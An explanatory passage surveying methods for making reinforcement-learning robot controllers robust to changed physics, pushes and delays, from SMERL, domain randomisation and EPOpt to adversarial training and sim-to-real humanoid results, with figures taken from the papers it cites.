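Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested yet another kind of change, random sensor noise. They used PPO to control two chaotic systems from physics instead of robots: the Lorenz equations, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. They trained ten policies at each of five entropy levels without noise, then added noise and measured

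(cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise

On the Lorenz system, the loss generally shrank as entropy increased. On the other system, it shrank up to an intermediate level of entropy and then grew again.

The entropy bonus faded to zero in the first quarter of training, so all the policies trained on the same objective after that. Any lasting benefit probably came from the kind of solution early randomness led to. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) found that randomness smooths the return landscape in some tasks, and Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for signs of flatness in the finished policies. The more robust policies tended to have smaller weights and lower Fisher information, meaning that a change in the weights altered their commands less. This correlation doesn't show that flatness caused the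 robustness. The rise and fall on the second system suggests that the best entropy weight has to be found separately for each task.

### Several policies to choose from

A random policy doesn't learn which of its routes are blocked. If it picks evenly among five routes and two are open, it succeeds in 40 per cent of episodes, however many it runs. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2020) proposed SMERL (structured maximum-entropy reinforcement learning), which learns distinct solutions and then selects one by trying them.

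The policy receives an extra input z, a latent variable that acts as a label from 1 to 5. The program draws z at the start of each training episode and keeps it fixed, so one network contains five policies. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the robot's state. The diversity reward is

r_div = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label, and p(z) is 1/5. If the discriminator is certain and right, the reward is ln 5, or 1.61. If it has no idea, the reward is 0. The five policies therefore earn more when each visits states that the others avoid.

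Diversity alone would be useless, since a hopper can fall over in five distinct ways. SMERL pays the diversity reward only in episodes whose task return comes within 10 per cent of what an ordinary SAC policy achieved:

reward = r + 10 · r_div if the episode's return is near the best, otherwise r

Without this condition, the bonus of up to 16 points per step would overwhelm the task reward, which was about 3 points per step for a good SMERL hopper.

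After the environment changes, the program runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. Kumar and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with three seeds and three kinds of change that did not occur in training. They put an obstacle in the robot's way, applied a force to a joint early in the episode, or switched off some of the motors for up to 100 steps (two of Hopper's three, in an episode of 200 steps).

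This table shows the returns of one run's five Hopper policies under the force, from *One Solution is Not All You Need*.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 664 | 658 | 613 | 630 | 631 |
| 50 | 668 | 618 | 602 | 623 | 632 |
| 70 | 376 | 585 | 618 | 612 | 630 |
| 90 | 191 | 547 | 633 | 605 | 635 |

Policy 1 is the best under nominal conditions and the worst under the largest force, where it keeps 29 per cent of its return. Policy 5 scores 5 per cent less under nominal conditions but loses none of its return under that force. Someone who had kept only Policy 1 would have concluded that Hopper can't withstand the largest force.

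The choice of policy mattered less with obstacles. At the greatest obstacle height in the paper's tables, the five Hopper policies scored between 528 and 562, so choosing the best one gained only 34 points over policy 1. For the walker, policy 4 scored 614 and policy 1 scored 500 at a height of 0.4, but all five policies scored below 480 at 0.5. On HalfCheetah, one policy was best at every obstacle height, so there was no need to switch.

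Averaged over seeds, SMERL did at least as well as ordinary SAC under all three kinds of change, including motor failure. Part of this advantage comes from having five tries, because SAC with five labels but no diversity reward also beat a single SAC policy in almost every test. SMERL did better still, which is evidence that diversity itself helps. A version that gave the diversity reward at all times did better than SMERL when the walker's motors failed, but was less consistent elsewhere.

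### What the choice costs

SMERL first needs an ordinary SAC run to establish what return counts as near-optimal. Training SMERL then took about six hours on Hopper or Walker2d, the same as SAC. The results were sensitive to the 10 per cent margin. Kumar and colleagues chose both the margin and the bonus weight by testing on HalfCheetah with one of the obstacles, so the HalfCheetah results are not entirely a test on unseen conditions.

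The five trial episodes could be a bigger problem for a real robot than the training. Under the largest force, the trial that uses policy 1 probably ends in a fall. The robot also needs a way to measure its return after the change, and the change has to last long enough for the trials to be useful. SMERL can therefore find a policy that suits a permanently weak motor, but it can't try five responses to a single unexpected push.

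Its theoretical guarantee is also narrow, covering a changed environment only if the best policy there was nearly the best in training and moves the robot in exactly the same way in both. An obstacle on one of two good routes meets these conditions because the other route is unaffected, but a heavier torso doesn't because it changes the result of every command.

All five policies can fail when the change is large. The walker policies scored between 794 and 894 without any force. At a force of 90, four of them scored below 40 and the best scored 122, so there was no useful policy to switch to.

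## Training on varied conditions and against an adversary

SMERL learns five gaits under one set of physical conditions and chooses between them later. The alternative is to vary the conditions during training, so that the policy has already experienced changes such as a heavier torso or a shove. These changes can be random or chosen by a second learner that searches for the most damaging ones.

### New physics in every episode

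Domain randomisation changes ordinary training the least. At the start of each episode, the program draws a set of physical parameters p, such as masses, friction and motor strength, from ranges that a designer has chosen. It runs the policy for one episode with those parameters, then updates it with PPO, SAC or another standard algorithm as if every episode came from the same task. Training therefore maximises

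average over p of J(π, P_p)

where P_p is the dynamics with parameters p. The policy doesn't receive p. A simulated step costs about the same as before, but training usually needs more steps because the policy has to work for many bodies instead of one.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm in MuJoCo to push a puck to a target, then ran the policies on a real arm without further training. They varied 95 parameters in the simulation. Each link's mass ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and the puck's friction ranged from 0.1 to 5. The sensor noise and the time between commands changed at every step. Each policy trained on about 100 million steps, or roughly 46 days of simulated movement, which took eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

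A policy without memory trained under fixed physics failed all 10 trials on the real arm. The same kind of policy trained under varied physics succeeded in 8 of 12. In simulation with randomly drawn physics, the fixed-physics policy succeeded 51 per cent of the time and the varied-physics policy 83 per cent, so the simulated test greatly overestimated how well the fixed-physics policy would do on the real arm.

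They then trained a policy with memory while holding one parameter fixed at a time. With everything varied, the policy succeeded in 89 per cent of real trials. This fell to 64 per cent with fixed link masses, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction, 29 per cent with fixed timing, and 25 per cent without sensor noise. Each figure comes from only 12 to 28 trials, but the last two drops are large. For this arm, varying the timing and adding sensor noise mattered more than varying masses and friction.

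### How the objective picks the gait

Average return is only one possible goal. Suppose training could produce any of four hopping gaits, and the torso is equally likely to have any of five masses. The returns in this table are invented.

| Gait | Very light | Light | Normal | Heavy | Very heavy | Average | Average of worst two | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,800 | 2,400 | 300 | 2,100 | 650 | 300 |
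| Flexible | 2,700 | 3,200 | 3,400 | 3,100 | 1,100 | 2,700 | 1,900 | 1,100 |
| Sturdy | 2,500 | 2,700 | 2,800 | 2,600 | 1,700 | 2,460 | 2,100 | 1,700 |
| Cautious | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,980 | 1,950 | 1,900 |

Ordinary training uses only the "normal" column, so it selects the fast gait. Domain randomisation selects the flexible gait, which has the highest average. An objective that counts only the worst two masses selects the sturdy gait. A pure worst-case objective selects the cautious gait, even though it is the slowest at the normal mass.

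The best choice of gait depends as much on the range of masses as on the objective. Without the very heavy torso, the flexible gait has the best average, the best result on its worst two masses and the best minimum, so the very heavy torso is the only reason to prefer the sturdy or cautious gait. If the real robot will never be that heavy, including that mass in training makes the robot slower with no benefit.

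### Training on the worst models

EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) maximises the return on the worst fraction ε of the sampled models:

average of J(π, P_p) over the models with J(π, P_p) ≤ Q_ε

Q_ε is the return that a fraction ε of the models fall at or below. Setting ε = 1 gives domain randomisation, and as ε approaches zero, training approaches optimising for the worst case alone.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy on versions of MuJoCo's Hopper that vary in torso mass, ground friction, foot-joint damping and armature. In each round, it samples 240 hoppers and runs the policy once on each. It then updates the policy with TRPO, using only the 24 episodes with the lowest returns (ε, the fraction kept, is 0.1). Because each hopper gets only one episode, a low return may reflect an unlucky start rather than difficult physics.

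The 200 training rounds used 48,000 episodes, or up to 48 million steps, 24 times as many as Chen and colleagues used for PPO. Starting with a small ε made learning unstable because the update mostly discouraged bad episodes before the policy had found any good ones. Each of the first 100 rounds therefore used all 240 of its episodes.

The researchers tested the finished policies on a grid of physical parameters.

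| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average model | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| All sampled models (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Worst half (ε = 0.5) | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Worst fifth (ε = 0.2) | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Worst tenth (ε = 0.1) | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Worst twentieth (ε = 0.05) | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

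Varying the models alone nearly doubled the mean return. Training on only the worst tenth then lowered the mean by 161 points but more than doubled the 10th percentile. The 5th percentile rose much less, so some hoppers still fell early. Training on only the worst twentieth barely helped even those hoppers, and it cut the median to 15 per cent below its level when training on everything (ε = 1). Training on the worst half gave slightly lower returns at the bottom of the distribution than training on everything, so the effect of ε is also uneven.

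Policies trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 became unstable at even slightly different masses. An EPOpt policy trained on masses around 6 succeeded at almost every mass tested. Another policy, trained with the mass fixed at 6 while the other three parameters varied, still coped with a broad range of masses, though less well than one trained with varied mass. Some of the robustness evidently carries over to a parameter that didn't vary in training, perhaps because a way of hopping that works with poor grip and stiff joints also leaves more margin for extra weight.

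### An opponent that pushes

A designer can vary only parameters that the simulator has, and has to guess the ranges. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead treats every modelling error as an extra force on the body and trains a second policy to choose that force. This method, known as RARL, is a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

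max over π, min over ν, of the expected return J(π, ν)

Here π is the robot's policy and ν is the adversary's. At each step both receive the state, π sets the motor commands, and ν applies forces of limited size at fixed places on the robot. The adversary pushes the foot on Hopper, both feet on Walker2d, and the torso and both feet on HalfCheetah. Training alternates between updating π for some rounds while ν stays fixed and updating ν while π stays fixed. Each set of updates requires its own episodes, so a good part of the simulation goes into training an adversary that the designer later discards.

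The adversaries learned to time their pushes in ways that random forces rarely would. Hopper's adversary pushed backwards while the robot was in the air. It pushed upwards when the foot was on the ground, which reduced the foot's grip. On the inverted pendulum, the adversary sometimes pushed the pole in the direction the cart was already moving, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up.

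Pinto and colleagues used TRPO to train 50 policies per task, with and without the adversary. The next table gives the returns of the best policy of each kind when nothing disturbed the robot.

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Training against the adversary therefore did little or no harm to normal performance, and on two bodies the RARL policy was faster. When the torso mass or the friction changed, the RARL policies generally kept more of their return. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, this held for most combinations of mass and friction. Neither mass nor friction had varied in training, which supports the idea that the adversary's forces can stand in for other errors.

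The size of the modelling errors that the adversary can imitate depends on its force limit. Adding 1 kilogram to the torso adds 9.8 newtons of weight. In the version of RARL that Chen and colleagues tested, the adversary could push with 5 newtons. Even if all of that force pressed down on the torso, it would imitate about half a kilogram of extra mass, or 3 per cent of Hopper's mass. A stronger adversary could imitate larger errors, but Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. If the forces are so large that the robot fails whatever its policy does, no command looks better than another.

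### An opponent that alters commands

Action-robust training lets the adversary interfere with the motor commands instead. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions. If a is the policy's command and ā the adversary's, the robot executes either

a with probability 1 − α, and ā with probability α

or a blend of the two at every step,

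(1 − α)·a + α·ā

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the adversary's power. The designer doesn't have to specify any ranges of masses or friction.

Tessler and colleagues compare the takeover version to sudden pushes and the blended version to a change in mass. The comparison to a change in mass fits well because, with α = 0.1, the adversary can reduce a full-power command from 1 to 0.8, which is like making the motors 20 per cent weaker. The comparison to pushes fits less well because takeovers occur independently at each step. An episode of 1,000 steps contains about one run of three or more takeovers, and three steps in Hopper last 24 milliseconds. The pushes in Chen and colleagues' tests last four times as long.

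The takeover version has stronger theoretical support. When the set of states is finite and the calculations are exact, alternating between the two players reaches the best solution, and at least one of the best policies needs no randomness. The blended version sometimes requires a random policy. The experiments used neural networks trained with a variant of DDPG that always gives one command per state, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply to either version in those experiments.

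On Hopper, the researchers tried five values of α, four update ratios and three kinds of exploration noise, with five seeds for each combination. They tested the policies without an adversary, on masses not used in training. The takeover version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15 and worse outside that range. The blended version often did about as well, but small changes in the settings could change its results drastically. These Hopper results slightly overstate performance because the researchers used the same tests to choose the settings.

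The other MuJoCo tasks are a fairer test because the experiments on them reused the settings from Hopper. On most of these tasks, both versions beat ordinary DDPG, with and without disturbances. But on the inverted pendulum, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn to balance the pole. Giving the adversary more updates than the policy also lowered performance on Hopper, although in theory the takeover version should give the same result in either order.

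In the blended version, the new training objective improved the policy almost as much when the adversary did not interfere while the robot gathered data. The takeover version helped only when the adversary also interfered during data collection. The two methods may therefore work for different reasons. Takeovers may help partly by showing the policy unusual states, as diverse starting states do.

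### Working out the physics while moving

All these objectives optimize a single gait for every body, whereas a policy with memory can estimate which body it has and choose a gait to match. In the table of four gaits, choosing the best gait for each mass would give an average of 2,940, versus 2,700 for the flexible gait. The real gain would be slightly smaller because the policy needs time to identify the mass.

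Peng and colleagues (2017) gave their policy a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past states and commands from step to step. The network learned what to put in this summary through training. The puck slides further when friction is low, so a summary that reflects friction leads to better pushes, and training reinforces it. The critic received the true parameters, which made its estimates more accurate. The finished policy doesn't need these parameters because it runs without the critic.

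An older approach trains a separate network to predict named parameters, such as mass and friction, and gives the predictions to the policy. This requires someone to list the right parameters in advance. A learned summary doesn't need such a list, but it can only learn to recognise differences that occur in training.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 83% | 67% (12 trials) |
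| Last eight states and commands | 87% | 70% (20 trials) |
| Recurrent memory | 91% | 89% (28 trials) |

The policy with recurrent memory did best, with 25 successes in 28 trials against 14 in 20, but the difference could be due to chance. The benefit of varied physics is much better established, since the policy trained with fixed physics never succeeded on the real arm. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91 per cent of the time with a packet of crisps taped under the puck, which changed how it slid.

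The estimate can also go into the training process. Rajeswaran and colleagues (2016) let EPOpt run on an unfamiliar hopper and then updated the probabilities of the simulated models by Bayes' rule:

new probability of p ∝ old probability of p × probability of the observed motion under p

Training then continued on models drawn from the new distribution. The unfamiliar hopper's mass and friction were far from the initial guess, but after 5 episodes on it the policy reached a return above 2,500, which roughly means hopping for the whole episode without falling. After 11 episodes the policy was good. TRPO, starting from random weights, would need more than 20,000 episodes on that hopper. This comparison doesn't count the large amount of simulation between those episodes, and the unfamiliar hopper was also simulated, with only two unknown parameters. The method tests many candidate values of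 p, so the computation it needs rises steeply as more parameters become uncertain.

### Plain variety against specialised methods

The early papers each compared a new method mainly with ordinary training with fixed physics, so it was unclear how much of the gain came from the method and how much from the varied training conditions. To test this, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ordinary algorithms in varied environments too. They compared two of these, PPO and the related A2C, with EPOpt and with RL², which gives the policy a memory for adapting to each environment. The six control tasks included versions of Hopper and HalfCheetah in another simulator. Ordinary algorithms trained in varied environments often generalised better than the specialised methods.

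This is less of a contradiction than it seems. In EPOpt's own results, the entire gain in mean return came from varying the models, and focusing on bad cases then lowered the mean. EPOpt's advantage was at the 10th percentile, which is largely obscured in an average over test environments. EPOpt also discards nine tenths of its episodes, so it needs a great deal of simulation to work well. With less simulation, using all the data may work better.

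### Twenty algorithms under the same tests

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, allows a much broader comparison. The main test covers 20 algorithms, 14 designed for robustness and 6 standard ones, in 220 altered settings. Half of the settings are for online algorithms, which train by running the simulator, and half are for offline ones, which learn from a fixed set of recorded steps. The tasks include Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, as well as a maze, a robot hand and a racing car. Each algorithm trained with five random seeds, and each policy ran for 20 episodes per setting.

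The settings fall into four levels of severity. For the three running robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the harshest by 0.6 or 1.4. The robust methods outscored the standard ones at every level, but both groups scored much lower at the harshest level than at the mildest. The robust methods led by 10.3 points on the normalised scale at the mildest level and 5.1 at the harshest, or about 335 and 166 points of return on Hopper's scale.

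Online methods that vary the environment, such as domain randomisation and RARL, beat the average standard method by 9.6 points, but part of this lead comes from the algorithms they build on. They beat those algorithms by only 6.6 points (95 per cent interval 3.8 to 9.6). Online methods that change the learning rule, most of which train against false observations, beat their own base algorithms by 5.5 points. Some of these methods trained for about 5 million steps, while ordinary PPO trained for 2 million, so the extra training may explain part of their gain.

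The gains were smaller in offline training, where policies learn from a fixed dataset. Three methods that learn a generative model of the physics scored 9.8 points higher than the average standard method but only 2.5 points higher than their own base algorithm, and the interval for the 2.5-point gain includes zero. The dataset may contain few examples of what happens under altered physics, and offline algorithms already avoid commands that the data don't cover.

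The narrow training ranges probably explain much of the shrinking lead. On the running robots, the library's domain-randomised SAC trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. Only the mildest of the four test levels touches this range, so the results show how well training on small variations prepares a policy for large changes. A policy trained on the full range from 0.6 to 1.4 might have done much better at the harshest level, possibly with a lower score under normal conditions, but the comparison doesn't include one.

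### What a method is for and what it is good at

A separate set of 44 settings on Hopper, again half online and half offline, tests one kind of change at a time. Among the online methods, domain-randomised SAC did best under changed physics, which it was meant to handle, and also when commands or readings arrived late. Training against false observations, combined with memory and a penalty for changing commands, did best against observation errors and also against command errors.

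The second overlap makes sense because a false reading harms the robot only by changing its command, so a policy that has learned to recover from bad readings has also learned to recover from bad commands. It is less clear why varied physics should help with delays. Part of the reason may be that a robot with unusually strong motors overshoots in much the same way as one that reacts late. A method's stated purpose does not fully predict what it does well, and Chen and colleagues caution that the rankings also depend on the task and on how each change is applied.

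Real robots usually face several changes at once. For Hopper, the combined test draws on the conditions of a real humanoid. It varies friction, mass and motor strength, adds noise to the motors, delays each command by one or two steps, and pushes the torso with 119 newtons for 0.08 seconds every five seconds. Each push changes the speed of a 15-kilogram hopper by about 0.6 metres per second. Chen and colleagues tried only their strongest online and strongest offline methods under combined changes, and both fell below half of their normal score on Hopper and Pusher. The delay alone removes about two-thirds of Hopper's score, and the combination is worse than any of its parts, so Hopper must keep less than about a third of its normal score.

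The Pusher test is even harsher, with links between 0.03 and 32 times their normal mass, a far wider range than Peng and colleagues trained on. No policy could be expected to push accurately with an arm far too heavy for its motors, so the Pusher result is weaker evidence of brittleness than the Hopper result. Moving the goal by 25 centimetres, without changing the arm, lowered the Pusher score by about a quarter.

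### A humanoid in a second simulator

Moving a policy to a different simulator tests it against differences that nobody deliberately chose. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran this test on policies for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid, before running them on the real robot.

Their method starts from a simple observation about domain randomisation. Suppose a joint turns a limb with rotational inertia I, and the program adds 20 per cent to it. The motion then follows

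1.2·I × acceleration = torque

which is the same as

I × acceleration = torque − 0.2·I × acceleration

A heavier limb behaves exactly like the normal one with an extra torque that opposes acceleration. Changes in friction, gravity or motor strength are also equivalent to extra torques that depend on the robot's state. But randomising parameters can produce only the kinds of torque that the simulator's equations contain. Many simulators leave out the uneven pull of a motor's magnets or the way a gear's resistance depends on its previous movement, and some don't allow the softness of contacts to change during training.

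Cha and colleagues therefore produce the extra torques with a small neural network. The program gives the network new random weights at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. At every step, the network turns the robot's state into a torque for each joint, up to a set limit. Nobody trains this network, so it isn't an adversary, and it doesn't need data from the real robot. Unlike ordinary noise, it produces the same disturbance for the same state throughout an episode, so the policy can learn to recognise the disturbance and compensate for it.

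To help with that, a recurrent network summarises recent observations and is trained to reconstruct quantities that the real robot can't measure well, such as its forward speed and the injected torques. The puck-pushing policy uses memory in the same way, but without an explicit target for what the summary should contain.

The resulting policies were more robust than those from existing methods, in simulation and on the real humanoid. The tests included rough ground, unfamiliar friction and altered dynamics. Cha and colleagues present the random torques as a replacement for randomised parameters, but someone still has to choose the limit on the torques. A random network is also unlikely to reproduce the behaviour of any particular gear or motor. It only gets the policy used to many different errors, in the hope that the real errors are no worse.

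### What robots that withstand pushes show

Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce fragile controllers. A 100-kilogram humanoid trained only in simulation walked on a real floor, and the Minitaur recovered from all ten pushes. These robots learned with the same families of algorithms as the fragile hoppers, so the algorithm alone can't be the cause of the hoppers' fragility.

These robots also differ from Hopper in other ways, so it is hard to say what makes them robust. One possible reason is the spring-like controller that many of them have at each joint. But Cha and colleagues trained two policies for the TOCABI robot, one that sets target angles and one that sets torques directly, as Hopper's does, and both worked on the real robot. A spring-like controller may help, but a policy can evidently be robust without one.

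The EPOpt experiment isolates the cause better because it changed only the physics during training and kept the body, reward, algorithm and network size the same. The mean return across the test models rose from 1,710 to 3,224. This result and the large effect of wider starting poses on Walker2d show that much of the brittleness comes from the training set-up, and that people can often train a policy to handle a particular change if they expect it.

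Current practice with humanoids follows that approach. The reference training ranges that Chen and colleagues use for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, include delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds and a sudden velocity change of 1 metre per second every five seconds. That change is more than twice what their standard test push gives Hopper, and a standard Hopper policy is trained without either delays or pushes.

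Better training doesn't remove the weakness entirely. In simulated tests of five methods on the G1 with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, the two policies with the highest performance scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes. SPiDR, a method that trains on varied physics and adds a penalty where the outcome is uncertain, combined performance and survival most consistently.

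The same experiments show that a policy can succeed under varied conditions while overstraining the robot. When a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered friction, mass and delay, domain-randomised PPO matched SPiDR's success rate of 99.6 per cent. But SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joint limits within the allowed amount in 84 per cent of episodes, while domain-randomised PPO never did. PPO was rewarded for opening the drawer, and forcing the joints to their limits opened it under every condition tested.
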